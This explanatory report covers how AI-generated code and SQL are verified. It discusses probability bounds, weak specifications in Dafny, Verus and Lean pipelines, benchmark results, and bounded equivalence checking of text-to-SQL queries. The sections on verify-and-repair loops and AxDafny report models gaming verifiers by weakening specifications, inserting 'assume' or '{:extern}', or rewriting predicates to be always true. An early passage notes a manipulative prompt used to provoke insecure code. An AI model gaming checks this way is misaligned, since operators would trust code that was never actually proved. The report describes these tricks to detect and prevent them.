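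In the first experiments, BEAVER and a rival method each had 100 runs of the model per prompt. The rival drew complete responses at random and added up their probabilities. On 100 mathematical word problems, BEAVER placed the average chance that Qwen2.5-14B would write a correct formula between 0.395 and 0.439, while the rival's range was 0.356 to 0.704. The researchers also tried to provoke insecure Rust code with a manipulative prompt. For the smaller model Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 68 of 204 cases as risky, and the rival certified 9.

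Later experiments tested five models on toxic text and insecure code, with up to 2,500 runs per prompt. BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling for toxic text, but only 1.2 times as many for insecure C and C++ code. Its large advantage on code in the earlier experiments was therefore probably due in good part to their tighter limit on runs, although the programming language and prompts also changed.

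The method currently requires the model's next-token probabilities, so a company that rents a model over the internet generally can't use it. The responses in the experiments had at most 32 tokens, or two to three lines of Rust. The bounds assume that the model samples from its unmodified distribution, but many products change that distribution. "Secure" means only that a scanner found no problems in the code using its rules.

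Even with a tight bound on the probability that a model writes an acceptable command, an operator must decide whether to run each one. Knowing that the probability is between 0.98 and 0.99 helps in comparing the model with another, but the operator cannot determine from that range whether the command now waiting to run is acceptable.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each output is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent. The probability that n outputs are all right is 0.99ⁿ:

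20 outputs: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82
100 outputs: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, an agent that takes 100 steps would finish without a mistake only about one time in three. To do so 99% of the time, it could make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

Real errors are rarely independent. If each output has a 0.99 probability of being right, but errors may be dependent, the probability that 20 outputs are all right can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, and for 100 outputs anywhere from 0 to 0.99. The probability is highest when errors all occur together, for example because the model has misunderstood the returns policy and gives every customer the wrong refund on the few days when it makes any errors.

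Conventional software largely avoids the risk of a new error on each call because a programmer writes the function once. A correct function is still correct on the millionth call. An operator can get the same advantage by having a model write a refund function, then checking and reusing it, instead of having the model work out each refund separately.

A model has to write new tool calls each time, but a sound verifier rejects the wrong ones, and the model can then try again. If each attempt passes with probability 0.6, five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. The model would therefore deliver an accepted output for about 99% of tasks, and every accepted output would meet the specification.

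Tests don't give the same protection. Suppose that of a model's 100 attempts, 60 are right and pass the tests, 35 fail, and 5 are wrong but pass. Then one in 13 accepted outputs is wrong, and retrying until an output passes doesn't lower that rate.

### The intent gap

No algorithm can certify that the intent gap is closed, as Lahiri notes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024). Suppose two users make the same request to remove duplicates from a list, but one wants to keep a single 2 and get [1, 2, 3, 4], while the other wants every 2 removed, leaving [1, 3, 4]. An algorithm that sees only the request and a proposed specification must give both users the same verdict, so it is wrong for one of them. More context, such as the surrounding code or earlier conversations, makes such cases rarer but cannot exclude them, so only the user can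 confirm that the specification is the intended one.

Automated checks can still identify where to ask a person about a specification. Lahiri proposes two measures that need only a few examples of correct behaviour. A specification is sound on these examples if it accepts the correct outputs, and complete to the extent that it rejects deliberately altered outputs.

Lahiri's specification for the stricter reading requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number occurring exactly once in the input is in the result. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it accepts the correct answer [1, 3, 4] and rejects both [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3]. However, it also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, and [4, 3, 1], which is in a different order. Accepting the duplicate is clearly a flaw in the specification. Accepting the different order is a flaw only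 if the user cares about order, which no measure can determine.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, asks the user such questions. It has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different results, and asks the user whether a particular result is right, so the user never has to read a formula. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, which are tidier than real work.

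Lahiri acknowledges that there has always been a gap between what customers ask for and what they mean, so in principle the problem is not specific to language models. A human programmer could just as easily have forgotten that the shop never refunds delivery charges, and proving the code correct would not have revealed the mistake either.

Lahiri nevertheless thinks AI widens the gap, because models produce code faster than people can review it and because their code looks right even when it isn't, which makes errors harder to spot. The first reason held at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. Lahiri's argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Developers in the TiCoder study misjudged AI-written code more than half the time without help, but they didn't judge human-written code for comparison. Lahiri's statement that AI amplifies the gap "to an unprecedented scale"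 is an informed opinion rather than a measured result.

In conventional software development, when a programmer and a tester each read a refund rule, they sometimes understand it differently, and the failed test that follows exposes the ambiguity. A single prompt to a language model produces only one reading, so there is no such failure to reveal the problem. An operator can add a second reading with fairly little effort by having the head of payments work out a dozen refunds by hand, including one with a delivery charge, before seeing what the model wrote.

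Models may also help narrow the gap, because they make specifications easier to produce. Most conventional software never had a formal specification. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, including some that an established tool for inferring such conditions had missed.

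## Short functions: what a verifier's approval does and does not establish

A verifier can accept 99% of the functions a tool writes even if hardly any of them come with a statement of what they should do. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline for which this is roughly true, then measured what the verifier's approval established.

Short functions suit this kind of study because their proofs are manageable, researchers have collected thousands of them in benchmarks, and most come with tests that check whether the accepted code works.

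### From a prompt to a verified function

Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline of their own, VCG. It uses Dafny as an intermediate language between the user's English and the Python or Rust that finally runs. Seven agents share the work, all of them running Claude Opus 4.7. The main steps are:

1. A planner reads the description and divides the problem into components.
2. A specification agent writes down in Dafny what each component must do.
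3. An implementation agent writes the Dafny code.
4. A proving agent runs the verifier, reads the error messages, makes repairs and tries again.
5. Dafny's compiler translates the accepted components into Python or Rust.

The user never has to read Dafny, which is convenient but means that nobody outside the pipeline looks at the specification. The proof is about the Dafny code, so it carries over to the Python or Rust only if the translation is correct.

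A rejection in step 4 does not show that the code is wrong, because a correct program with a correct specification can fail to verify if it lacks a strong enough invariant (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). An agent can respond to the error message by repairing the code, improving the proof or, unless something prevents it, weakening the specification.

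The researchers reproduced a simpler pipeline, published by Li and colleagues in 2025, and again used Claude Opus 4.7. The example its prompt gives the model to imitate is a method with no postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements, which are ordinary test cases. Dafny checks `expect` statements when the program runs but assumes they hold during verification. Most of the model's output had the same structure, so the verifier had very little to prove.

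### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

"Verified" can refer to at least three properties of such a function, and Vempaty and colleagues measured them separately:

- **Acceptance:** the verifier reports no errors.
- **Binding:** the function's postconditions refer to the specification.
- **Fidelity:** the specification captures what the user asked for.

Binding needs an exact rule. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the postconditions of a method and S the separate file that contains its specification. Preds(S) is the set of predicates and functions that S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names that appear in Eᵢ. The method is bound to its specification when

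n ≥ 1, and p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ) for some i and some p ∈ Preds(S)

At least one of the method's postconditions refers to something from the specification file. A program can check this in under 10 milliseconds because it only compares names.

Comparing names can reject a complete specification and accept an inadequate one. The Dafny refund function from earlier has a complete specification, but it would fail the rule because its postconditions state the conditions directly and mention no named predicate. A postcondition that refers to a predicate that is always true, however, would pass.

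The researchers illustrate the difference between binding and fidelity with a function that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, their example looks roughly like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0. The postcondition then becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true, so the verifier accepts. The method also satisfies the binding rule, because its postcondition mentions `MaxCorrect`.

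This specification is wrong as well as weak. The largest number in [−3, −1] is −1, which violates the postcondition, so the verifier would reject a correct implementation and accept the one that always returns 0. In a verify-and-repair loop, an agent using the verifier's error messages would move away from the correct program.

A faithful specification must require that the result occurs in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The table shows which results each postcondition allows for [5, 3, 7], where the right answer is 7.

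| Postcondition | 0 | 5 | 7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| r ≥ 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| r occurs in the list | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| No number in the list exceeds r | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both of the last two | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed | Rejected |

For this list, the postcondition r ≥ 0 rules out negative results and nothing else.

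### Accepted with almost nothing to prove

Vempaty and colleagues ran the reproduced pipeline ten times on every problem in three collections of Python tasks. HumanEval, the easiest, has 164 problems. The last two rows of the table give shares of the accepted functions.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
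| With any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Bound to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The researchers emphasise the roughly fortyfold gap between acceptance and binding. The more telling figure is probably that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval functions (1,539 of 1,625) had no postcondition at all. The binding rule can fail a function whose postcondition is good but names no predicate. When a function has no postcondition, however, the verifier has no claim about its result to check.

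The proofs still ruled out some crashes and endless loops, because Dafny checks that a program is well formed and that its loops end. A function that always returns 0 would also pass these checks, so they do not show that a function computes the right result.

Of the 1,640 attempts, 1,519 passed HumanEval's standard tests, but only 1,270 passed an extended set. The verifier had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 of the accepted functions, more than a fifth, gave a wrong answer or otherwise failed. The verifier could not detect a wrong answer in a function without a postcondition.

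Functions with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one, by 14.0 percentage points on HumanEval and by 6.5 and 9.4 points on the other two collections. These differences do not show that writing postconditions makes code worse, because the model may have written them mostly for the harder problems, and the HumanEval comparison includes only 86 functions with a postcondition.

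The researchers caution that the gap may reflect the prompt more than the model, because they tested only one model and the prompt included an example without postconditions. They do not blame Li and colleagues, whose pipeline worked as intended, but they object to summarising such a pipeline by its acceptance rate. The objection seems justified, because a reader who sees "99.1% verified" will assume that somebody proved the answers right.

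### Bound to the wrong specification

VCG rejects any component that fails the binding rule. An internal audit before its launch found that about 27% of accepted components failed the rule, although the researchers acknowledge they would need the original records to validate this figure. With the check in place, all 18,008 verified components that VCG produced in the study were bound to a specification.

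To find out how many of them were right, the researchers used Rust, where they could require a proof for every component. They chose 208 basic programming tasks called MBPP-Rust and 687 LeetCode problems from *VeriContest*, a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026). They again ran ten attempts per problem.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode) |
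|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failing hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

About one in eight fully verified programs failed tests that the pipeline had not used. The most obvious explanation is a specification that misses part of the requirement, but a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a mistake in the tests or a timeout would also cause a failure, and the study does not separate these causes.

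The researchers also took the 1,316 fully verified LeetCode programs that passed the hidden tests and compared their specifications with the reference specifications in VeriContest. Only 535, or 40.7%, passed every check. The other 781 programs had passed the tests and had valid proofs, but they were proved against specifications that did not match the reference. Some of these specifications may have differed only in their preconditions.

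Even if the current code works, this difference matters when a model rewrites the function. If the specification also allows wrong programs, the next version can be one of them, and the verifier will accept it too.

### Testing the specification

The specification checks in that comparison came from Xie and colleagues, who wrote a tool called Post2Exe. The tool runs the postcondition rather than the code. It translates the postcondition into a small Rust program that checks whether the postcondition allows a proposed answer for a given input. It then applies much the same two measures as Lahiri's, using answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. For the list [5, 3, 7], the condition r ≥ 0 would allow the wrong answer 0, which would show that the condition is too weak.

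The right answers come from a reference program that has passed the online judge. Xie and colleagues produce wrong ones by having a language model write plausible but faulty versions of this program, using another tool to make small mechanical changes to its code, and altering some answers directly. A typical problem has about 270 right answers and 2,600 wrong ones.

The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions in the researchers' own benchmark, even though their procedure required experts to review every specification by hand. One was for a LeetCode problem in which the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number does not occur. The specification did not require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it allowed the answer [−9, −8]. A reviewer can easily overlook this omission because they would not expect a position in a list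 to be −9.

Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions. The rest included conditions about infinitely many values, which no program can check one by one, and people had to review those. The method also depends on already having correct answers. A benchmark has a reference program that supplies them, but an operator who asks a model for a new function has no such program.

The dozen refunds that the head of payments worked out by hand would work as tests of the specification, since a specification that allows the shop to refund a delivery charge would fail on one of them. A business stakeholder can also help with this check without learning any formal logic, because the question is only whether a customer who paid 100 dollars, including 8 for delivery, may get all 100 back.

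Dafny can use the same examples without running anything. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), each example becomes an assertion, a statement that the verifier has to prove:

```
var m := Max([5, 3, 7]);
assert m == 7;
```

When Dafny verifies code that calls a method, it uses only the method's postcondition, not its body. The postcondition r ≥ 0 does not imply that the result is 7, so the assertion fails and reveals the weak specification, even before anyone has written the method's body. If the code had used `expect` instead of `assert`, Dafny would have assumed that the result is 7 and accepted the program.

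*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a way to detect weak specifications without known answers. The tool makes small changes to a verified program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on inputs that the precondition allows. If a changed version gives a different result from the original, the specification permits both results. The changed version and the input then form a certificate of weakness that anybody can check with Dafny, without trusting the tool.

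If the refund function lacked its last postcondition, the second program could be the version that always returns 0. For a request of 5 dollars on an order of 10 dollars, the original returns 5 and the second program returns 0, so the specification does not determine the refund. A person still has to decide whether this is a fault, because some specifications allow several answers on purpose. For example, a route planner may return any of the shortest routes. A specification that allows only one answer can also be wrong, like the refund rule that does not account for delivery charges.

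Weak specifications were a problem before language models. *DafnyCert* describes a study of three verified distributed systems in which Fonseca and colleagues used a small patch to switch off one system's protection against duplicate requests, and the system still verified. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Specialists made these mistakes in systems that other people relied on, so it would be surprising if a model working from a one-sentence request avoided them.

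Clover, an earlier system proposed by Chuyue Sun and colleagues in 2023, tried to catch mistakes by comparing a model's outputs with one another. Vempaty and colleagues describe its method as closed-loop consistency checks among code, specification and tests. Such checks can catch independent mistakes, which rarely agree, but they miss a misreading of the request that all the outputs share. Post2Exe instead takes its right answers from a program that an online judge has accepted. Clover's evidence is also thin, since Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) count 62 human-written examples in *VERINA*. They also object that Clover combines specification and proof in a single task, which makes it hard to tell where a model failed.

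### Keeping the model from changing the question

Sometimes the operator already has a good specification, and the risk is that the model will alter it or evade it. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a verify-and-repair loop with four checks against this:

1. A program compares the files before and after and requires every original precondition and postcondition to be still there.
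2. A text filter rejects constructs that switch off the verifier. One is `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. Another is `{:extern}`, which tells it to trust code that it cannot see.
3. Dafny verifies the file.
4. A second language model looks for tricks that the other checks miss, such as a predicate that the first model has rewritten so that it is always true.

If the file comparison works as described, it permits new clauses. An extra precondition on the main function would therefore pass, even though it would weaken the guarantee, because every original clause would still be in place. The researchers' final scoring prevents this by forbidding any change to the given specification, and an operator who copies the comparison should forbid such changes too.

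In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) designed their filters partly around such cheating strategies, which they had identified during their experiments. They also guarded against a model opening a comment in one part of the file and closing it in another, which would turn the specification in between into a comment, though no model did this.

On 250 competition problems with specifications in Dafny, AxDafny produced verified solutions for 141, or 56.4%, with up to 20 attempts each. GPT-5.5, with one attempt and no feedback, produced them for 29, or 11.6%. The comparison shows the value of the whole loop of attempts and checks, but not how much of the gain came from the checks and how much from the extra attempts.

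Breen and colleagues then translated the verified solutions to Python and ran the original competition tests. Of 127 solutions to the easy and medium problems, only 38 passed, while 83 exceeded the time limit and 6 exceeded the memory limit. None failed because of a wrong answer. Dafny's translation to Python can produce slow code, which accounts for some of this. The rest is due to the specifications, which defined the correct answer but did not limit running time. For example, a program that finds the largest of a million numbers by comparing each with every other would satisfy a perfect specification of the maximum, but it would need about a trillion comparisons.

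If timeouts caused most failures of verified code in this study, they may also have caused some of the 124 and 229 failures in VCG's Rust figures. The share of wrong specifications may then be lower than 11% to 15%. An operator who cares about speed has to test for it or put it into the specification.

### How often models succeed

Success depends heavily on the language. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications, without descriptions in English, and asked for code and proofs. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from loose descriptions. The models usually had five attempts per task. The researchers published these results in September 2025:

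| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are from the middle column, so an operator who used only one model would have done much worse. The researchers suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny because Rust's numbers have a limited size, and the proof has to show that no calculation exceeds it. They attribute the low rate in Lean mostly to training, since models had seen far more Lean proofs about mathematics than about code.

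The researchers also inspected a small random sample of the successes by hand. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. Nearly a quarter of the sampled proofs were therefore valid but proved something other than what was intended.

Two other benchmarks test the subtasks separately. VERINA, by Ye and colleagues, has 189 tasks in Lean, and VeriContest uses Verus. In both, a model had one attempt at each task.

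| Subtask | OpenAI o3 on VERINA | GPT-5.5 on VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | 72.6% | 97.5% |
| Write the specification | 52.3% | 57.2% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 4.9% | 13.8% |
| All three from the description | No figure | 6.8% |

The columns differ in language and difficulty, so they do not measure progress from one model to the other. But in both, code was easiest, specifications were much harder, and proofs were hardest by far.

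For proofs, this is now out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reused 423 of the Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. In the original set-up, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, hardly more than GPT-5 had. Yao then let the same model reason before answering, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% of the tasks with 10 calls per task and 95.0% with 50. Much of the apparent weakness in Lean therefore came from how researchers ran the test.

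Results on VERINA show a similar change. In *P³* (2026), agents given the specification and access to Lean's tools produced code with an accepted proof for up to 74.6% of the tasks. The 4.9% that o3 scored came from a single attempt, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The most complete result is from October 2026. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all 1,007 problems then in VeriContest into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems to prove. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. Half of the proofs took under three and a half minutes, the median cost was $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Lean's kernel checked each proof, and the agents could not change the code or the theorem.

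Part of the improvement over 13.8% comes from repeated attempts. The agents could submit a proof up to 40 times and read the errors, although most needed only one submission. In the VeriContest study, GPT-5.5 rose from 14.5% to 48.5% on a sample of 200 problems when it could repair its proofs ten times. The newer model also contributes. On the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 proved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten, using Verus as the benchmark prescribes. It may have seen some of those proofs in training, since they had been public since May.

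Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier, so an independent replication would be welcome. Their translation can also change a specification's meaning. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. Agents compared others with the originals and found no errors, but they reviewed only samples from two groups. This seems to leave 138 specifications without a completed test or an individual review.

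The agents also worked from specifications that experts had already written and reviewed, which most operators don't have. GPT-5.5's results on VeriContest suggest how much this helps. Multiplying its separate success rates for specification, code and proof gives 7.7%, close to its 6.8% on the whole task. If every proof succeeded, the same multiplication would give 56%, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from wrong specifications. This estimate is rough because it treats the three subtasks as independent. Newer models may also write better specifications.

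The remaining failures would also be harder to notice. The verifier reports a failed proof, and the operator can then try again or go without the function. But if the specification is wrong, the operator receives an accepted function that looks exactly like a correct one.

Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well their result carries over to customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. Size is another obstacle, since the best agent in *Vero* (2026) completed only 27 of 43 larger Lean projects. The refund function is small enough that neither size nor proof is a problem, and proving it would probably cost about a dollar. The head of payments' time would cost more, since working out a dozen refunds by hand might take an hour or so.

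## Database queries: checking whether two queries always agree

In text-to-SQL, a language model translates a question such as "Which customers have no orders?" into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and the database runs the query. A head of sales might use the resulting list to write to people who have registered but never bought anything. Generated SQL is probably the executable output that business users encounter most often, but they rarely see the query and can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

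Somebody had to write down what a correct answer is for the refund function, but a database query can be checked against another query. If an analyst has already written a correct query for the same question, the model's query is right when it returns the same result as the analyst's on every database the shop could have.

### How researchers score text-to-SQL

Text-to-SQL benchmarks come with a reference query for every question, written by a human annotator. BIRD, one of the most widely used, has a development set of 1,534 questions about 11 databases, from healthcare to football. The official scoring program runs the model's query P and the reference query Q on a single test database D and compares the results:

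score(P, Q) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same rows, and 0 otherwise

The comparison ignores row order and duplicate rows. A query that lists a customer twice therefore gets the same score as one that lists them once, although a total calculated from the longer list would be wrong.

A bigger weakness is that D is only one database. One BIRD question concerns districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, describe a model's query that asked for incomes above 8,000 and a reference query that asked for incomes between 8,000 and 9,000, which in SQL includes 8,000 itself. The lowest income in the test database is 8,110, so the two queries agreed and the model got its point. (It deserved the point, as it happens, because the reference query was the wrong one.)

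Testing two queries on more databases can reveal more differences between them. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generated a large number of random databases and kept a small set that exercised the reference query thoroughly. When *SynSQL* (2026) required queries to agree with the reference on specially constructed databases as well, accuracy on BIRD fell by 6–9%. But two queries that agree on every database tested can still differ on another.

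### Customers with no orders

A model could answer the head of sales with either of these queries:

```
SELECT id FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer FROM orders);

SELECT id FROM customers
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE orders.customer = customers.id);
```

Both queries look like fair translations of the question. Suppose the shop has customers 1 and 2 and two orders, one from customer 1 and one from a guest. The guest has no account, so the customer field of that order holds NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value.

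Comparing anything with NULL gives neither true nor false in SQL but a third value, unknown, and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. For customer 2, the NOT IN condition works out as follows:

2 NOT IN (1, NULL) = not (2 = 1 or 2 = NULL) = not (false or unknown) = unknown

The query therefore leaves out customer 2. It also leaves out customer 1, who has an order, so it returns no customers. The NOT EXISTS query finds no order whose customer field equals 2, so it returns customer 2.

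| Customer field in the orders table | NOT IN returns | NOT EXISTS returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 2 |
| 1 and NULL | Nobody | Customer 2 |

The two queries agree until the shop receives its first guest order. From then on, the NOT IN query returns an empty list, which the head of sales might mistake for good news. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of conditions in *VeriPIE* to warn banks that a query for accounts without a matching payment could silently miss some.

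### Searching for a database on which they differ

No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they agree on all databases. The problem is undecidable. A bounded equivalence checker settles for a smaller claim:

for every permitted database D with at most k rows in each table, P(D) = Q(D)

For the two queries above and k = 1, the check goes roughly like this:

1. The checker sets up a database with variables in place of values. The customers table has one row, with the number c. The orders table has at most one row, with a customer field o that may be NULL.
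2. It adds the rules that the real database enforces, for example that every customer has a number.
3. It turns each query into a formula. The NOT IN query returns c if there is no order, or if o is not NULL and differs from c. The NOT EXISTS query returns c if there is no order, or if o is NULL, or if o differs from c.
4. It adds the condition that the two results differ, and an SMT solver searches for values that make everything true at once.
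5. If the solver finds values, they describe a database on which the queries disagree. If there are none, the checker raises k by one and starts again, up to a limit that the user sets.

Here the solver immediately finds a counterexample, with c = 1 and a single guest order. If the shop's database does not allow orders without a customer, step 2 includes that rule, which excludes the only kind of row on which the queries differ, so they are equivalent for tables of any size. Whether the model's query is correct can therefore depend on a database rule that appears in neither query.

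A completed check up to k rows per table covers every value that the checker's model allows in those rows, which no set of test databases could do. The queries may still differ on larger tables, and business questions often contain thresholds that can cause this. For example, a query for customers with more than five orders differs from a query for customers with more than six only if some customer has exactly six orders. If the orders table has at most five rows, both queries return nobody, so a check up to k = 5 finds no difference.

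In benchmarks, though, small bounds are enough to distinguish most queries that differ. In *Bound to be Complete*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their checker, SQLution, on 271 pairs of queries known to differ. Each pair consisted of a model's answer and the reference answer to a question from Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark. SQLution distinguished 191 pairs at a bound of 1, 257 at 2 and 269 at 4, and the last two needed a bound of 10. Its bound counts distinct rows, so a table can contain many copies of the same row, which makes each bound somewhat more powerful than the same bound in the procedure above.

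Anyone can confirm a counterexample by loading it into a real database and running both queries. A report that no counterexample exists requires more trust, because it depends on the checker having translated SQL correctly, including oddities such as NULL.

### Ten systems, scored again

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used bounded checking to find out how far BIRD's official scores can be trusted. The researchers built on *VeriEQL* (2024), a checker that reached a verdict on over 70% of 24,455 query pairs in its own evaluation. VeriEQL could not handle many operations on dates and text, so they added them. They represented a date, for instance, as three whole numbers, with rules for month lengths and leap years. These additions raised the share of query pairs that the checker could translate from 85% to 95% for the leading system.

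They obtained the queries of ten high-ranking systems from the developers, took those that had passed the official test, and checked each against the reference with bounds from 1 to 5. They ran every counterexample in SQLite, an ordinary database program, and discarded the 4–7% on which the two queries agreed. Queries that the checker could not translate, or could not decide within ten minutes, still counted as correct.

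| System | Official accuracy | Official rank | Accuracy with SpotIt | Rank with SpotIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL | 71.3% | 1 | 58.8% | 3 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.8% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.9% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.5% | 2 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4% | 10 | 51.4% | 10 |

Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points across all ten systems. The checker usually found a counterexample within a few seconds. The researchers also tried each counterexample on the other systems' queries, which lowered scores by up to one more point. In total, 207 of CSC-SQL's queries passed the official test but differed from the reference.

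SpotIt measures disagreement with the reference query, which is often wrong, so a drop of ten points or more under SpotIt doesn't mean the official score overstated a model's accuracy by that much. The researchers inspected a random sample of 50 of CSC-SQL's disagreements by hand. The model's query was at fault in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%, which leaves the reference at fault in about 64%. If the same shares hold for all 207 disagreements, about 54 were real mistakes by the model. Those mistakes would lower its accuracy by 3.5 points instead of 13.5, although a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error.

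One faulty reference query was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The annotator tried to exclude the results "-" and "+-" with `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats `'+-'` as a separate condition that is false, so the query excludes only "-". On the test database, the faulty query and the model's query returned the same date of birth.

One ambiguous question was how many male patients had been tested in certain years and met some further conditions. One query counted examinations and the other counted patients. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both defensible, because a hospital might want to know its workload or the number of people it treated.

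On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test with queries that differed from the reference. The reference was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in only 2. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited part of BIRD and of the newer Spider 2.0, and also found errors throughout both. Like any specification, a reference query can be wrong, so proving the model's query equivalent to the faulty protein query would only have meant that both were wrong.

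### Which databases count?

A solver may show that two queries disagree by using a database that no business would have. Asked for the average playing speed of a football team, one model used SQL's built-in average, which skips missing values, while the reference query divided the sum by the total number of rows. The queries differ in result only if a speed is missing, and none is missing in BIRD's data.

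SpotIt+, the successor by Tremante and colleagues, tries to exclude such cases. It collects rules that hold in the test database, such as "this column is never empty" or "this value lies between 30 and 60". A language model then judges whether each rule would hold beyond that database, and can widen ranges that are too narrow. SpotIt+ kept 1,916 of the 6,264 candidate rules for BIRD. With these rules, the ten systems scored 6.1 to 8.8 points below their official results, so a good part of the original drop came from databases that Tremante and colleagues consider unrealistic.

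Rules collected from data can also hide real differences. In the district example, incomes ranged from 8,110 to 12,541. A rule limiting incomes to that range would have excluded 8,000, the only value on which the queries differ, and the checker found the difference only because the language model had relaxed the rule. Similarly, until the shop introduces guest purchases, its data support the rule that every order has a customer, and under that rule the NOT IN query is correct. An operator would do better to rely only on rules that the database enforces, because the database would then reject the first guest order and somebody would have to investigate.

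SQLution makes the check faster and applies it to more of SQL. It represents a query as a function f(t) that gives the number of times a row t appears in the result. Two queries then differ exactly when

f₁(t) ≠ f₂(t) for some row t

The check takes duplicates into account. If the orders table contains the same row twice, a query that removes duplicates returns that row once, while a query that keeps them returns it twice. For queries from Spider, the median time to find a difference was 8 milliseconds, compared with 47 milliseconds for Polygon, an earlier checker. Polygon also found a difference for only 140 of the 271 differing pairs with bounds of up to 4, mostly because it does not support some of the SQL features in those queries.

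Gaps in coverage are still a practical problem. Neither SQLution nor SpotIt can handle window functions, which analysts use for rankings and running totals. Klopfenstein and colleagues tested two models on Spider 2.0, whose questions are closer to real company work, and SpotIt could translate only 51% of the relevant query pairs for one model and 61% for the other.

*SeQLean* (2026) describes a tool that works in the proof assistant Lean. If its automatic method does not determine whether two queries are equivalent, a language model proposes a proof or a counterexample, which Lean checks before the tool accepts it.

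### When there is no reference query

*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that real users' questions come without a reference query, so a deployed system usually has nothing to compare the model's query with.

Sometimes a reference query is available. If an analyst's report takes an hour to run and a model proposes a faster version, the old query is the reference, and a counterexample shows the model what to repair. Developers also have reference queries while they train a model. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes using VeriEQL during training to catch queries that match the reference only by chance on the training database. VeriEQL is switched off once the model is in use.

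For a new question, the operator can limit the damage from a bad query by using a read-only account and a time limit, but neither ensures that the answer is correct. Database rules such as "every order belongs to a customer" prevent some query errors, but only work if they fit the business. A shop that allows guest purchases could not use this rule.

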